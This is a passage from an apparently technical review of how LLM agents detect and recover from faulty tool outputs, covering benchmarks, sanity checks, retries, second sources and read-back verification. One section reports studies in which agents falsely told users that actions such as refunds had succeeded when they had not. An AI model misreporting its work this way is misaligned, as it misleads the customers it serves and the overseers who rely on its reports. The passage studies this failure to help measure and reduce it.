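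The estimated effect depended heavily on how the runs were graded. Gurram used a program that recomputed the correct result and compared the agent's answer with it. When three language models graded the same runs by majority vote, the estimate fell from 22.0 percentage points to 2.5. The reference texts given to these models described the task, as in "Weather analysis for Mumbai", but didn't include the answer, so the models could not tell whether a temperature was right.

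Earlier versions of the paper also reported how often an error passed from one stage of a run to the next. Gurram withdrew those figures because the scoring counted an error as reaching the second stage only if the answer was wrong, which made the rate of passing to the final stage 100 percent by definition. The new results cover only errors in the first call and models that are now old. They support the claim that one early error often makes the answer wrong, but they do not provide a value of c for each later step.

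### Recovery from silent and signalled faults

Zhu and colleagues used ToolMaze to measure how well agents recover from tool faults in tasks of about five to 15 steps. Each of the 400 tasks runs without a fault and with each of four kinds of fault. The faults are either signalled or silent, and either temporary (gone after one call) or permanent. An agent counts as recovering if it successfully retries the call after a temporary fault, finds another route, or stops when no route exists.

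The table gives the average recovery rates for nine models. Their prompt warned that tools might fail and told them to check whether results made sense.

| Fault | Disappears after one call | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Wrong output, no error | 27.7% | 17.6% |

If a wrong output disappears after one call, the agent only has to call the tool again. Agents recovered from these faults about a third as often as from temporary errors, which also require only a retry, so the difference must come mainly from whether agents saw a need to retry. The gap is smaller for permanent faults because they are hard to recover from even with an error message.

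Many of the wrong outputs contained visible clues, such as missing fields, contradictions or physically impossible values. With a standard prompt that did not mention faults, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still completed only 5.8 percent of tasks when a tool output was temporarily wrong, compared with 77.0 percent without a fault. Warning the models about faults raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate to 27.8 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 6.8 to 43.3 percent.

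Recovery was easiest when an agent could replace one failed tool directly with another. It was less common in tasks with longer chains and more branches. Among six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 percentage points in ordinary task success but only 4.9 points in recovery.

### What to undo after a late discovery

If the agent in the order example discovers the mistake before step 4, it has lost only some work. After step 4, it also has to repair changes outside the conversation. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) classifies the effects of tool calls as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. The note in the customer's record is reversible because the agent can correct it. The shop can't undo the dispatch once the replacement has left the warehouse, but it can compensate by arranging a free return. Sending medical results to the wrong patient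 would be irreversible, because nobody could make that patient forget them.

Sah and colleagues also distinguish a call from the change it makes in a system and from what that change means for the task. Cancelling the replacement would undo the change in the order system, but the customer would still believe that the original parcel had gone to the old address. The agent must also correct what it told the customer.

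The first priority is to stop anything still in progress, here by holding both parcels. Someone then has to repair or bypass the lookup, because another read from the same index would bring the error back. Next, the agent needs to find everything that depended on the false status. A log of calls and arguments would help it find the note, the replacement and the question about delivered orders. The log would not contain the address change, because the agent never made it. To find such omissions, the agent has to work through the plan again with the correct status and compare the result with what it actually did.

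Running the whole task again could make things worse by repeating changes that have already been made. *UndoBench* tests a related problem, in which a service makes a change but the confirmation never reaches the agent. This fault is signalled, because the agent sees a timeout, but the agent still has to work out what has already happened. When the software simply retried the call, 53.3 percent of trials produced a duplicate change, such as a second payment.

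Services can prevent such duplicates by accepting an idempotency key, a label that marks repeated copies of a request. In the test, the three services that supported these keys produced no duplicates when the software used the keys. But across all 12 workflows, the duplicate rate fell only to 45.4 percent, because many services ignored the keys. The test used two small, old models, but the duplicates depended mainly on the retry method and the service.

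In the order example, the agent has to cancel or compensate for the wrong action separately, because an idempotency key would not undo it. The corrected request has different arguments, so a service that derives keys from the arguments would treat it as new and leave the earlier change in place.

The conversation also needs correcting because it still contains the false status, the answer about delivered orders and the agent's own conclusions. Adding a warning may not be enough. In tests by Dip and colleagues, agents warned that a count was suspect still reported it in 64.4 percent of runs. It is probably safer to start a new conversation with the corrected status and a list of the changes already made, so the agent doesn't rely on the old value or repeat its actions.

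## Sanity checks and whether agents can be taught to make them

An agent can avoid this kind of repair work by rejecting a wrong value before using it. A sanity check tests a result against what the agent already knows, such as the possible range of a number, and needs no further evidence. These checks take little effort, but they miss faults that produce believable results, and researchers have had limited success in getting models to make them reliably.

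### Six checks that need no new evidence

Suppose an agent asks an expenses database what a company spent on travel in March. The database returns €41,200 for sales, €18,700 for research, €9,300 for support and a total of €69,200. The agent can check this result in six ways.

| Check | A fault it catches | A fault it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Range: is the value possible? | A negative amount for sales | €14,200 for sales, with two digits swapped |
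| Unit and type: is it the right kind of value? | The word "pending" in place of a number | Amounts in pounds that the database labels as euros |
| Totals: do the parts add up? | A list that leaves out support but keeps the full total | Claims missing from both the departments and the total |
| Agreement with earlier results | A total lower than the one the database gave for the first half of March | An error that was already in the earlier result |
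| Rough recomputation | A total ten times too large, when staff made about 200 trips at around €350 each | A total 10 percent too large |
| Relevance: does it answer the question? | Figures labelled "February" | February's figures labelled "March" |

If the database had failed to load the claims filed after 20 March, its answer would probably pass all six checks, because nothing in it would conflict with what the agent knows. Jeffries found that models checking an agent's answers could catch the errors once they had the facts missing from the tool's output, but a sanity check can't supply those facts.

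Agents seem to make some of these checks more readily than others. In the code-runner experiment by Yang and colleagues, Gemma-4-31B never adopted a small error that reversed the sign of the answer. On problems that raised one positive number to the power of another, it adopted 48 percent of the wrong results. Half of the wrong results on these problems had the wrong sign, so it must have adopted nearly all the others. It apparently checked that the answer was positive but did not estimate its size. Sums are easier to estimate than products, and the results from the 14 models fit this. When the sign was right, they adopted 20.5 percent of wrong sums and 64.4 percent of wrong products.

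Software can make a crude relevance check. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict which runs would fail, using only what was visible after the first search. Its main clues were how many words the question, the query and the returned page shared, how long the texts were, and whether the agent expressed uncertainty. Given one failed and one successful run by Qwen2.5-7B, the model would rate the failed run as riskier about 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This fell to 75 percent when the misleading pages were on a related topic.

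### The cost of false alarms

A check also has to leave correct results alone. Let p be the share of calls with a silent fault, d the share of faults that the agent reports, and f the share of correct results that it wrongly reports. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a report is right is

P(fault | report) = pd ÷ (pd + (1 − p)f)

In the trials by Kraishan, agents treated 58.8 percent of plausible wrong values as a problem, and did the same in 26.8 percent of trials where the tool had worked. At these rates, if 1 percent of calls were faulty, an agent making 1,000 calls would report about six of the ten faulty results and about 265 of the 990 correct ones. Only about 2 percent of its reports would be right. When the agent reported no problem, the chance of a fault would fall only from 1 percent to 0.6 percent.

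The 26.8 percent figure is uncertain because it comes from only 306 trials, with a 95 percent interval of 17.8 to 36.5 percent. It excludes fault-free trials in which the tool returned a genuine error, such as a failed login, but some of the false reports may still be grading mistakes by the automated judge. Even at 17.8 percent, only 3 percent of reports would be right.

The assumed fault rate matters more. *RSure-Agent* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,229 runs by agents that analyse satellite and aerial images with tools for tasks such as detecting objects and measuring areas. The researchers did not introduce any faults themselves. Across three benchmarks, between 22.7 and 41.3 percent of the tasks that depended on a tool's findings still contained at least one wrong finding that came without an error message. In at least 82 percent of those tasks, the error reached the final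 answer. If agents in such a setting noticed real faults and reported false ones at the rates above, between 39 and 61 percent of their fault reports would be right. This comparison is rough because the fault rates are per task and the reporting rates are per result.

An agent should therefore concentrate its checks on tools that often go wrong and on results it is about to use where an error would do serious harm. With a reliable tool, a single report of trouble should lead to a quick check, such as a repeated read or a second calculation. If the agent discarded every result it doubted, it would lose 265 correct results to avoid six wrong ones. At a 2 percent chance of a fault, stopping the task is worthwhile only if acting on a wrong value would do at least 46 times as much harm as stopping. A large payment to the wrong account might do that much harm, but a poor restaurant suggestion would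 not.

Zhang and colleagues found that rejecting bad evidence helps only when the agent has a reliable answer to fall back on.

Reducing false alarms can raise the value of a report more than catching more faults does. If 1 percent of tool results are faulty, an agent that catches 58.8 percent of the faults can wrongly flag only 0.6 percent of correct results if half of its reports are to be right. At the same fault rate, a narrow check that catches just a fifth of the faults but wrongly flags only one in 10,000 correct results would be right in about 95 percent of its reports.

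### Telling agents to check

Kraishan tested whether asking an agent to check its results helps it notice tool faults. He added a line to the prompt telling the agent to check briefly, after every tool call, whether the result was what it expected. Claude Haiku 4.5 ran 480 trials with this line, half of them with its reasoning mode on. It noticed 59.6 percent of plausible wrong values, compared with 60.6 percent without the line, which is no real change. False alarms and recovery did not change either.

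Yang and colleagues tested three more detailed instructions on six models:

- Compare told the agent to find the main claim behind its answer and compare the tool's result with its own knowledge and the requirements of the task.
- Verify told the agent that if a result conflicted with what it knew, it should make one substantially different check, such as a new query or another method of calculation.
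- Disclose told the agent to state any conflicting claims in its answer and explain which one it used.

The table shows accuracy when the tools returned correct results, and adoption when they returned plausible wrong ones.

| Tool and measure | No instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search: accuracy | 94.2% | 90.9% | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| Search: adoption | 75.4% | 67.6% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
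| Sub-agent: accuracy | 68.1% | 63.7% | 69.9% | 66.4% |
| Sub-agent: adoption | 39.0% | 29.3% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Code runner: accuracy | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Code runner: adoption | 40.2% | 31.2% | 30.4% | 38.6% |

Compare reduced adoption of wrong outputs most for search and the sub-agent, but it also made agents less accurate when those tools were right. In search, nearly all of this loss came from Qwen3-30B, whose accuracy fell from 90.7 to 71.5 percent. When search results were altered, Qwen3-30B received the planted wrong answer on only 204 of 418 questions under Compare, compared with about 378 in an average round without it, probably because it answered many questions from memory without searching properly. With the sub-agent, Compare cut the adoption of false claims about novels from 33.0 to 11.4 percent, but accuracy on the true summaries fell from 60.0 to 49.5 percent.

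Verify had the best balance, since it lowered adoption for all three tools and barely reduced accuracy. Its effect varied widely between models. GPT-5.4-nano's adoption of wrong numbers from the code runner fell from 60.4 to 31.3 percent, while Qwen3-30B adopted more of the sub-agent's false claims than before. The averages may understate what Verify can do, because every search in the experiment returned the same wrong answer, so a new query could not reveal the right one. But more calls don't guarantee a better check. *When Tools Silently Lie* points out that an agent may repeat a computation, look at unrelated rows or go back to the same unreliable source.

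Several differences could explain why these instructions had some effect and the single line had none. Kraishan counted remarks about a problem, whereas Yang and colleagues counted final answers that used the wrong value. The single line was also vague, while Compare and Verify described what to compare or what to do next. Kraishan notes that a short disclaimer had helped the models tested by Sun and colleagues, and suggests the difference is that those models judged one output on request, while an agent in the middle of a task has to notice the problem as it follows a plan.

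I think the most important difference is probably whether the agent had anything to compare the result with.

 

The Compare instruction lowered adoption by 12.6 points for facts that never change, which models often know, and by 4.3 points for facts that change quickly. Much of the data in the simulated trading accounts and vehicles was new to the model, so an altered share price might not conflict with anything it knew. Other successful instructions fit this pattern. The required `retrieval_status` line worked well on visibly unusable payloads, and warnings helped in ToolMaze, where many wrong outputs contained contradictions or impossible values.

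### Training agents to resist wrong results

Yang and colleagues also tried to train three open models to resist wrong results, using search questions. In supervised training, the model imitated example runs. One version used 194 successful runs with correct search results, and another added 64 runs in which Qwen3-30B had resisted a wrong result. In preference training, the model saw 327 pairs of responses to the same wrong result and learned to prefer the one that resisted it. In reinforcement learning, it practised on 452 questions with both correct and wrong results and earned a reward for each correct answer.

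Each cell in the table gives two changes in percentage points, first in how often the models adopted wrong results and then in their accuracy when the results were correct. Before training, the models adopted 67 to 83 percent of the wrong results.

| Training | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, correct results only | −1.2 / −1.2 | +12.1 / −11.0 | −6.1 / −7.2 |
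| Supervised, with examples of resistance | −4.5 / −2.2 | +9.7 / −8.9 | +4.4 / −3.6 |
| Preference | −4.8 / −1.7 | −1.4 / −0.7 | −1.1 / −0.2 |
| Reinforcement | −2.5 / −0.7 | +2.4 / +0.2 | +0.8 / 0.0 |

Only preference training lowered adoption of wrong tool outputs in all three models, and the reductions were small. Supervised training harmed GPT-OSS-20B most, perhaps because all the examples came from a Qwen model. A fourth method, in which Gemma-4-12B learned from a teacher model's predictions, raised adoption slightly and cut accuracy with correct tool outputs from 93.1 percent to between 58.6 and 73.0 percent.

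These were small training runs, so they don't show that training cannot work. Resistance to wrong results is also hard to learn from search tasks. When every result supports the same wrong answer, the model earns a reward only if it can already answer correctly without searching, and training on a few hundred questions won't supply the facts it lacks.

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, got better results with broader practice. They trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B by reinforcement learning on simulated service tasks and added noise to some of the attempts. In those attempts, simulated users gave ambiguous, inconsistent or redundant information, and tools failed outright or returned incomplete, misleading or redundant output. Each task had 64 attempts, at most half of them with noise. Training began without noise, and the software added more whenever the model's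 success rate with noise came within five percentage points of its rate without it.

On noisy versions of six kinds of task, models trained with noise succeeded 1.3 to 7.0 percentage points more often than models given the same reinforcement training without it. Qwen3-32B's success rate on airline tasks, for instance, rose from 39.0 to 46.0 percent. The models trained with noise also did 0.5 to 3.0 points better on the ordinary versions, so the training did not keep them from using working tools.

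The training needed a mixture of clean and noisy attempts. When Chen and colleagues added noise to every attempt, Qwen3-8B completed 13.3 percent of noisy delivery tasks, compared with 21.5 percent under the full method, which used the mixture, and 16.0 percent after training without noise. It also completed only 14.8 percent of ordinary delivery tasks, compared with 21.3 percent after training without noise.

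These gains don't show that the models learned to detect silent faults, because they could come from better handling of unclear users or outright tool failures. The researchers did not report results for misleading output separately. In noisy retail tasks, the trained Qwen3-8B made 11.4 tool calls per task instead of 13.9, so it evidently didn't succeed by checking more often. The test also used much the same categories of noise as the training.

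Training could also target the agent's confidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that tools such as web search tend to make agents severely overconfident, and used reinforcement learning to reward both correct answers and accurate statements of confidence. The trained agents stated their confidence more accurately, and their answers remained about as accurate as before. Such an agent might at least warn the user about a doubtful result, although the training did not specifically target faulty tools.

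### Changing a model's internal activity

Yang and colleagues trained linear probes on the models' internal activations to tell correct code-runner results from altered ones. They used only runs in which the agent had accepted the result, so the probes were not simply detecting a decision to reject it. They then used activation steering to try to make the models act on this difference. They calculated the average change in activations between correct and altered results, and added a multiple of it to the activations while the model was working.

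On 100 new problems where the code runner returned wrong results, a small push lowered Qwen3-30B's adoption rate from 58 to 45 percent and raised its accuracy from 23 to 29 percent. The model still solved every problem when the code runner was correct. A push four times as strong cut adoption to 3 percent, but the model then solved only 10 percent of problems even with correct results.

The same small push lowered Gemma-4-31B's adoption from 28 to 25 percent and its accuracy from 17 to 7 percent, so the model was replacing some right answers with other wrong ones. Pushing the opposite way raised its accuracy to as much as 36 percent. The calculated change is evidently not a simple signal for "this result is wrong" that developers could strengthen in any model.

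### Ignoring a correct result

An agent that checks results against its memory can also reject a correct result because it is surprising. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) measured how often this happens. In 750 tasks from finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and property, a simulated tool returned a value that differed from the one a model was likely to remember, such as a share price that didn't match the model's training data. The model was supposed to call the tool and use its value.

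In the main comparison, 17 of the 19 models called the tool and then ignored its result in 0.7 to 5.5 percent of tasks. The other two, both old Llama models, did so in 11.2 and 30.4 percent. The 17 models more often made the mistake of not calling the tool at all, in 12 to 29 percent of tasks. Finance had the highest rate of ignored results. By a stricter automatic count that can penalise faithful paraphrases, the median was 12.2 percent in finance and 0.7 percent in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that models remember plausible values for share prices and similar figures, and that these compete with the tool's result.

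These rates are far below the adoption rates for wrong values, though the tasks and models differ too much for an exact comparison. Accepting a wrong output and rejecting a correct one are closely linked errors, because both can begin with a result that conflicts with the agent's memory. An unexpected chancellor in a search result and an unexpected price from a finance tool look the same to the agent, but it should trust its memory in one case and the tool in the other. Memory is a reasonable check on a fixed fact, such as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but a poor one on a value that changes, such as today's share price. An instruction to be more sceptical will reduce wrong acceptances at the risk of increasing wrong rejections, as Compare did.

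### When checks belong in code

Developers should write a check in code when they can state the rule in advance and it applies to every call. Rules about ranges, types, units and totals usually qualify. A coded check runs every time, however long the task is, and can have a very low false-alarm rate. Kraishan recommends validating a value where it enters the agent's context, which means in the harness or the tool's wrapper.

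A check in code can also turn a silent fault into a signalled one, which agents are much more likely to notice. The harness should usually withhold the bad value as well, because agents often use a value even when it comes with a warning. The limits therefore need to be chosen carefully, because a weather tool's wrapper that blocks every temperature below −20 °C will leave the agent without data during a real cold spell.

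Checking whether an output is relevant, or agrees with something the user mentioned earlier, may need a model because these checks are harder to write as fixed rules. Liu and colleagues combine checks in code with checks by a model. In one of their examples, an agent had to measure the area of small vehicles in an image, and the tool returned 506.6 square metres. The result passed the checks in code, but a model then examined the image with the tool's outline of the vehicles, found that the outline included a swimming pool, and rejected the result. After a correction, the tool returned 34.2 square metres, which was within the accepted range.

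The system also records how well each tool has performed on each type of task, and checks more strictly when the record is poor. This follows Bayes' rule, since a report of trouble deserves more weight when faults are common. With both the verification and the record switched on, the share of tool errors that reached the final answer fell by 21.3 to 25.9 percentage points across the three benchmarks. However, the method requires more than a plain sanity check, because each tool has to return evidence of how it reached its result, such as the outline, and many commercial services return only the answer.

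Checks written in code catch only the faults their programmers anticipated. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) tested rules for detecting silent failures in agents that extract data from technical datasheets. On two of the models, the rules caught all 53 planted failures, but the researchers had created those failures by withholding the very tools that the rules checked for. An agent that used the right tools on the wrong datasheet would have passed.

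## Asking again and consulting a second source

A sanity check can't reject a wrong value that looks plausible. An agent needs more evidence to catch one, and the source of that evidence determines which faults the agent can detect.

Suppose an agent asks a shop's reporting tool how many orders went to Leeds in March, and the tool returns 812. Repeating the call may give a different number if the fault was temporary. Rephrasing the question can show that the tool ignored part of it. For example, the agent could ask how many orders went elsewhere and how many there were in total, then check whether the numbers add up. It could also download the raw order records and count them itself, which avoids any mistake in the tool's counting. These steps probably won't help if the shop's database has lost some of the orders, but a separate source, such as the courier's delivery log, could show that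 some are missing. If the agent changes a record, such as an order's address, it can read the record back to check that the change was saved.

### Repeating a call and rephrasing it

Repeating a call helps only if the fault goes away. Dip and colleagues tested this with a harness that sent every call twice and gave the agent the second response. In the part of ToolMaze where wrong outputs disappear after one call, agents completed 60.4 percent of tasks with this harness, compared with 47.6 percent under the researchers' own method. On lasting faults in the researchers' own benchmark, agents gave a wrong count in 74.4 percent of runs with the second call and 74.0 percent without it. The second call also repeated a booking, payment or message an average of 2.36 times per run.

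Rephrasing can expose a lasting fault. For the catalogue with 212 tumour samples, 41 of which passed quality control, correct counts satisfy

N(tumour, passed) + N(tumour, not passed) = N(tumour)

or 41 + 171 = 212. If the service ignores the quality filter, all three queries return 212, and the sum fails. The harness that Dip and colleagues built sends the extra queries itself and withholds any count that fails. Across seven open models, it cut wrong answers from 74.0 to 1.7 percent of runs with the faults it was designed for. It rarely led to the right answer, however. In 95.8 percent of runs the agent reported that it could not determine the count.

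This test misses faults that keep the sums consistent. On six new types of fault, written after the method was final, wrong answers fell only from 61.1 to 24.5 percent. The test can also fail on a service that works correctly if some samples have no quality status or the data change between queries. A simpler test changes the filter's value and checks whether the count changes. It caught 26 of 28 misnamed filters that real services had ignored.

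Software should run these tests, because models run them badly. When Dip and colleagues told three GPT-5.6 models to run the count test themselves, the models gave few wrong answers, but their accuracy with a working service fell from 92.1 to 20.4 percent.

Solving a problem by another method has a similar effect to rephrasing it. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) gave two Claude models 31 mathematics problems and altered at most one tool result per run. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to solve x² − 11x + 24 = 0, the tool returned only the root 8. The model wrote that a quadratic usually has two solutions, factorised the expression and found the missing root, 3.

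Without a required check, Haiku solved 72.4 percent of the problems with an altered result and Claude Sonnet 5 solved 81.5 percent. When the harness made them reconsider before finishing, both solved all of them. Part of this gain may come from simply repeating the same call, since 11 of the 55 reconsidered runs did so and received the correct value. The problems were also easy enough to solve without tools. An optional checking tool helped much less, because the agents used it in only 26 of 109 runs.

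### Going back to the raw data

*When Tools Silently Lie*, by Zifu Tao and Changqing Yin, introduces ToxicBench, which tests agents that can return to the raw data. The agents answer questions about small tables of sales, marketing campaigns, stock or clinics. Software between the agent and its tools runs each call correctly but may alter the result before the agent sees it. In one task, Store B has the highest revenue, $450,000, but the agent receives "Store A" with the same amount. The tables never change, so an agent can always find the right answer by checking them.

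Tao and Yin run each task once with true tool results and once with altered ones. When an altered result reaches the agent, they record whether the agent then makes a fresh, relevant tool call, which they count as a check, and whether its final answer adopts the wrong value. This distinguishes an agent that never checks from one that checks and still gives the wrong answer.

The table shows results for a GPT model on 118 tasks in three agent frameworks. The last column covers only runs in which an altered result reached the agent.

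| Framework | Success, true results | Success, altered results | Adopted the wrong answer without doubt or a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 99% | 67% | 38% |
| smolagents | 98% | 59% | 53% |
| AutoGen | 92% | 66% | 27% |

Success rates fell by 26 to 39 percentage points. These figures probably understate the harm from an altered result, because in 14 to 26 percent of runs the agent never received one.

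Tao and Yin also compared kinds of alteration on a smaller set of tasks, averaging results over GPT, Claude and Qwen models in the same three frameworks.

| What the software altered | Success | Made a fresh check | Adopted without doubt or a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of a total, average or rate | 50% | 21% | 62% |
| Order of a ranking | 58% | 17% | 37% |
| Label attached to a value | 59% | 21% | 55% |
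| Treatment and control groups | 59% | 18% | 50% |
| Metadata, replaced with an old version | 65% | 67% | 33% |
| Retrieved evidence, biased towards a wrong answer | 69% | 44% | 22% |
| Meanings of two columns | 96% | 46% | 0% |

Agents seldom checked altered sizes, rankings or labels, and they did worst on these. A swapped label is hard to catch with a sanity check because the number is real. In one task the treatment group had a value of −0.145, but the altered result attributed it to the control group. One agent repeated the error, while another reread the rows and attributed the value to the right group.

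### Why a second attempt helped

Tao and Yin then tested three remedies with Claude Haiku 4.5 on the same 118 tasks. Each remedy ran the agent twice and used the second answer. The times are averages for runs in the altered condition.

| Method | Instructions for the second attempt | Success, altered results | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | None | 89% | 16.9 s |
| Plain second attempt | The question alone | 100% | 35.9 s |
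| Verification only | The question, the first answer and a request to check it | 90% | 33.6 s |
| Guarded version | The same, with a checklist for both attempts | 97% | 39.8 s |

The plain second attempt did best, although nothing in it told the agent to verify anything. This is probably because the software altered only one result per run, usually in the first attempt. Every call after that returned true data, so a second attempt could succeed even if the agent never suspected that the first had gone wrong.

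The ranking of the three remedies is less certain than it appears in the table. When people graded runs from 20 tasks with altered results, they marked every verification-only answer correct, whereas the automatic scorer had accepted 80 percent. In their grading, the verification-only remedy tied with the plain second attempt at 100 percent. They also confirmed that the plain second attempt did better than a single attempt, which they scored at 80 percent.

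In a controlled experiment, retrying or reviewing a wrong answer helped only when the second query result was true. Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked 24 questions about three public tables, on penguins, cars and bicycle hire. It first received a false number for each question and answered every one wrong. It then either started again or reviewed its earlier work, and in both cases received a new result for the same query. When that result was true, 48 of 48 fresh attempts and 47 of 48 reviews were correct, but none were when it was false again.

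Even then, the agent could have checked a false average against the sum and the count, because the raw rows and all other queries still worked. It never did so in the runs where the new result was false.

In another set of 1,572 runs, the software could alter results repeatedly, so a check could also return false data. In 101 of these runs, the agent checked and still adopted a wrong answer. Every relevant check had returned altered data in 78 of the 101. In the other 23, at least one check was unaltered, but the scorer could find the correct answer in what the check returned in only one run. These runs therefore give little reason to think that agents ignored good evidence.

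### Faults that both sources share

All of ToxicBench's checks draw on the same tables, so none could reveal an error in those tables. A second source can reveal such an error unless it has the same one. When one fault makes two apparently separate sources wrong in the same way, engineers call that fault a common cause.

Suppose 2 percent of a tool's results are wrong, and half of those faults also affect the second source. Then

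share of results with a hidden error = 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01

In about 1 percent of cases, both sources give the same wrong answer, so comparing them cannot reveal the error. If each source were wrong 2 percent of the time and their faults were independent, both would be wrong in only 0.04 percent of cases, and they would rarely give the same wrong value. Adding a third source whose faults have the same cause would not reduce the 1 percent. Faults with a common cause also limit voting among sensors, where the majority reading wins.

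*Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (Rovai, 2026) describes a project that compared two public catalogues of satellites and other objects in orbit. Before publishing, the project computed seven counts in two ways, in Python from the source files and by querying a database built from them. The two methods agreed on all seven counts, but three were wrong. In the largest error, both methods counted 932 objects that one catalogue listed as in orbit and the other as gone, when the correct number was 220.

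Both methods used the same list of status codes for objects that had left orbit, and treated nearly every other code as "still in orbit". But in one catalogue, a code could mark only the end of a phase of flight. That catalogue's record for the Gemini 8 spacecraft ended when it docked with another craft, so both methods counted it as in orbit, while the other catalogue correctly recorded its landing. Rovai found the mistake by reading the catalogue's documentation. The first correction, which gave 261, was also wrong because it misread two other codes.

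Rovai then asked three language models to write an independent check of the original count. Of the 75 programs they wrote, 72 reproduced the error. When the prompt included the catalogue's definitions of the codes, 29 of 30 programs still reproduced it. The test covered only one pipeline and one kind of mistake, but it shows that a separately written program is not a second source if it relies on the same assumptions as the first.

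When a second model checks an action, using a different data source helps more than using a different model. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, had two small models vote on whether to allow actions such as restarting a job or changing someone's access. The models approved 62.9 percent of unsafe actions when both read data from the same origin, and 22.9 percent when one read a separately maintained copy. Overall, changing the source reduced unsafe approvals by 40.9 percentage points, and changing the model reduced them by 11.3.

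When Zheng and colleagues repeated the test on financial documents, a second source gave no advantage, perhaps because the models were too weak. *FinVeriQA* (2026), which also covers financial questions, did find an advantage. When all the shared evidence contained false values, 65 percent of answers were wrong and unflagged after a check against that same evidence, compared with 23 percent after a check against independently sourced evidence.

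### Second opinions from other models

Developers often ask another model to check an agent's answer. Jeffries tested this by showing models false answers, such as the claim that the historical archive held exactly 20 documents from 1920. Each answer came with the tool's output, in either the incomplete or the clear wording.

Three models each judged 30 such answers, about missing totals, partly searched texts and estimated page numbers. They accepted the false answer in all 90 judgments with the incomplete wording and rejected it in all 90 with the clear wording. The answers were identical in both cases, so the wording alone changed the verdicts.

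Jeffries had asked the checking models to judge whether the tool output supported each claim, and they were doing that. In a further test, he took 46 false answers that agents had written from the incomplete wording. He varied the question and whether the checking models also received the missing facts. The table shows how many of 92 verdicts accepted the false answer.

| Question | Tool output only | Tool output and missing facts |
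|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 88 | 56 |
| Is the answer correct? | 90 | 0 |

Asking the checking model about correctness made no difference without the facts. When the question was about support, providing the facts helped only partly. Jeffries supplied the facts, but in ordinary use a checking model would have to find them.

Dip and colleagues also found that how well checking works depends on the evidence available. They had a language model judge each count and blocked the counts it rejected. When they gave the judge only the ordinary tool results, agents still gave wrong answers in 70.8 percent of runs. Adding the results of the extra queries lowered that to 6.1 percent.

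### Reading a record back after a write

A tool that changes something may report success before the change happens, or even if it never happens. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes a case with a laboratory machine that agents can control. The control software accepted a command in the wrong format and discarded it, so the caller believed a power supply was on when it was off. The recommended remedy is to follow every command with a second call that reads the machine's state.

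Agents also report changes that never happened. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 published runs on τ²-bench, the simulated customer-service test. Agents claimed success in 45 to 48 percent of the failed runs on airline and retail tasks. An agent might tell a customer that a $686 refund had gone to their card when the database had no record of it. Rates for individual models ranged from 13 percent for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to explain in its reasoning why the action should have worked instead of checking that it had.

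On telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the outcome, agents falsely claimed success in only 3 percent of failures. This suggests that independent checks discourage false claims, but telecom was the only domain with such checks. In AppWorld, a test with simulated personal apps, the rate was 75.8 percent among failed runs in which older models explicitly reported an outcome. Many of those agents had only read data before they reported success.

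Not all of these cases are silent tool faults, since an agent may never have tried to make the change. Advani also identified most false claims on τ²-bench from the wording of the last message in a failed run, so some of those claims may be true and the task may have failed for another reason. In either case, reading the record would show whether the change had been made.

Reading the conversation is a poor substitute for checking the data directly. Advani asked five language models to spot the false claims, using several prompts. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. They tended to accept confident closing messages as true. A simple classifier trained on word patterns scored 0.83, but when it flagged a tenth of the runs, half of those were false alarms. Advani therefore recommends checking the data directly when the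 stakes are high.

A useful check compares every field that matters, because a service may save only part of a record. In an example from *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026), the check has to confirm that an invoice exists and that its number and amount are right. The check also needs a third outcome besides "done" and "not done", because some services take time to copy a change to all their servers and an early read may return the old record. The harness should then wait and read again before it concludes that the write failed.

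Mansoor and colleagues tested this mainly on signalled faults, such as timeouts that arrive after an action has gone through. In simulated tasks with frequent faults, an agent that simply retried caused duplicate actions in 72 to 76 percent of runs. Reading the state before each retry reduced the share to 20 percent.

Reading back confirms only what the system has stored, so it would not have exposed the false delivery note about order 7315.

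### Deciding which results to check

A check is worth making when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the result is wrong, d is the chance that the check exposes the fault, L is the harm from acting on the wrong value, and c is the cost of the check.

In ToxicBench, a plain second attempt added 19 seconds. If 2 percent of results are wrong and a second attempt would expose half of those errors, it saves time on average when a missed error would take more than 1,900 seconds, or about 32 minutes, to fix. A mistaken payment to a supplier could easily take longer than that, but a wrong figure in a casual conversation usually would not. The calculation leaves out false alarms and the price of the extra model calls.

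Being able to reverse an action reduces L only if someone notices the error in time. A person who reviews a draft may catch a wrong number, but an incorrect automatic change to a database can go unnoticed for months, even if it is easy to reverse.

For a low-stakes result, the agent can repeat the read if the tool has temporary faults, and otherwise accept the answer. If an error would be serious but repairable, the agent can usually rephrase the query or go back to the raw data. Before an irreversible action, it should consult an independent source, or ask a person if there is none. Reading back after a write usually takes one call, so it makes sense for any write that matters.

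Checks also seem to be worth more just before the agent commits to a result. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) tested this with coding agents. With checks only in the closing phase (4 percent of all steps), the agents solved 76.6 percent of tasks at 1.29 times the normal cost. With checks at every fifth step (21 percent of steps), they solved 75.0 percent. The difference is small, but late checking needed only about a fifth as many checks. The harness should start the checks, since the mathematics agents rarely used a checking tool when it was optional.

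## Tool interfaces that state freshness, completeness and origin

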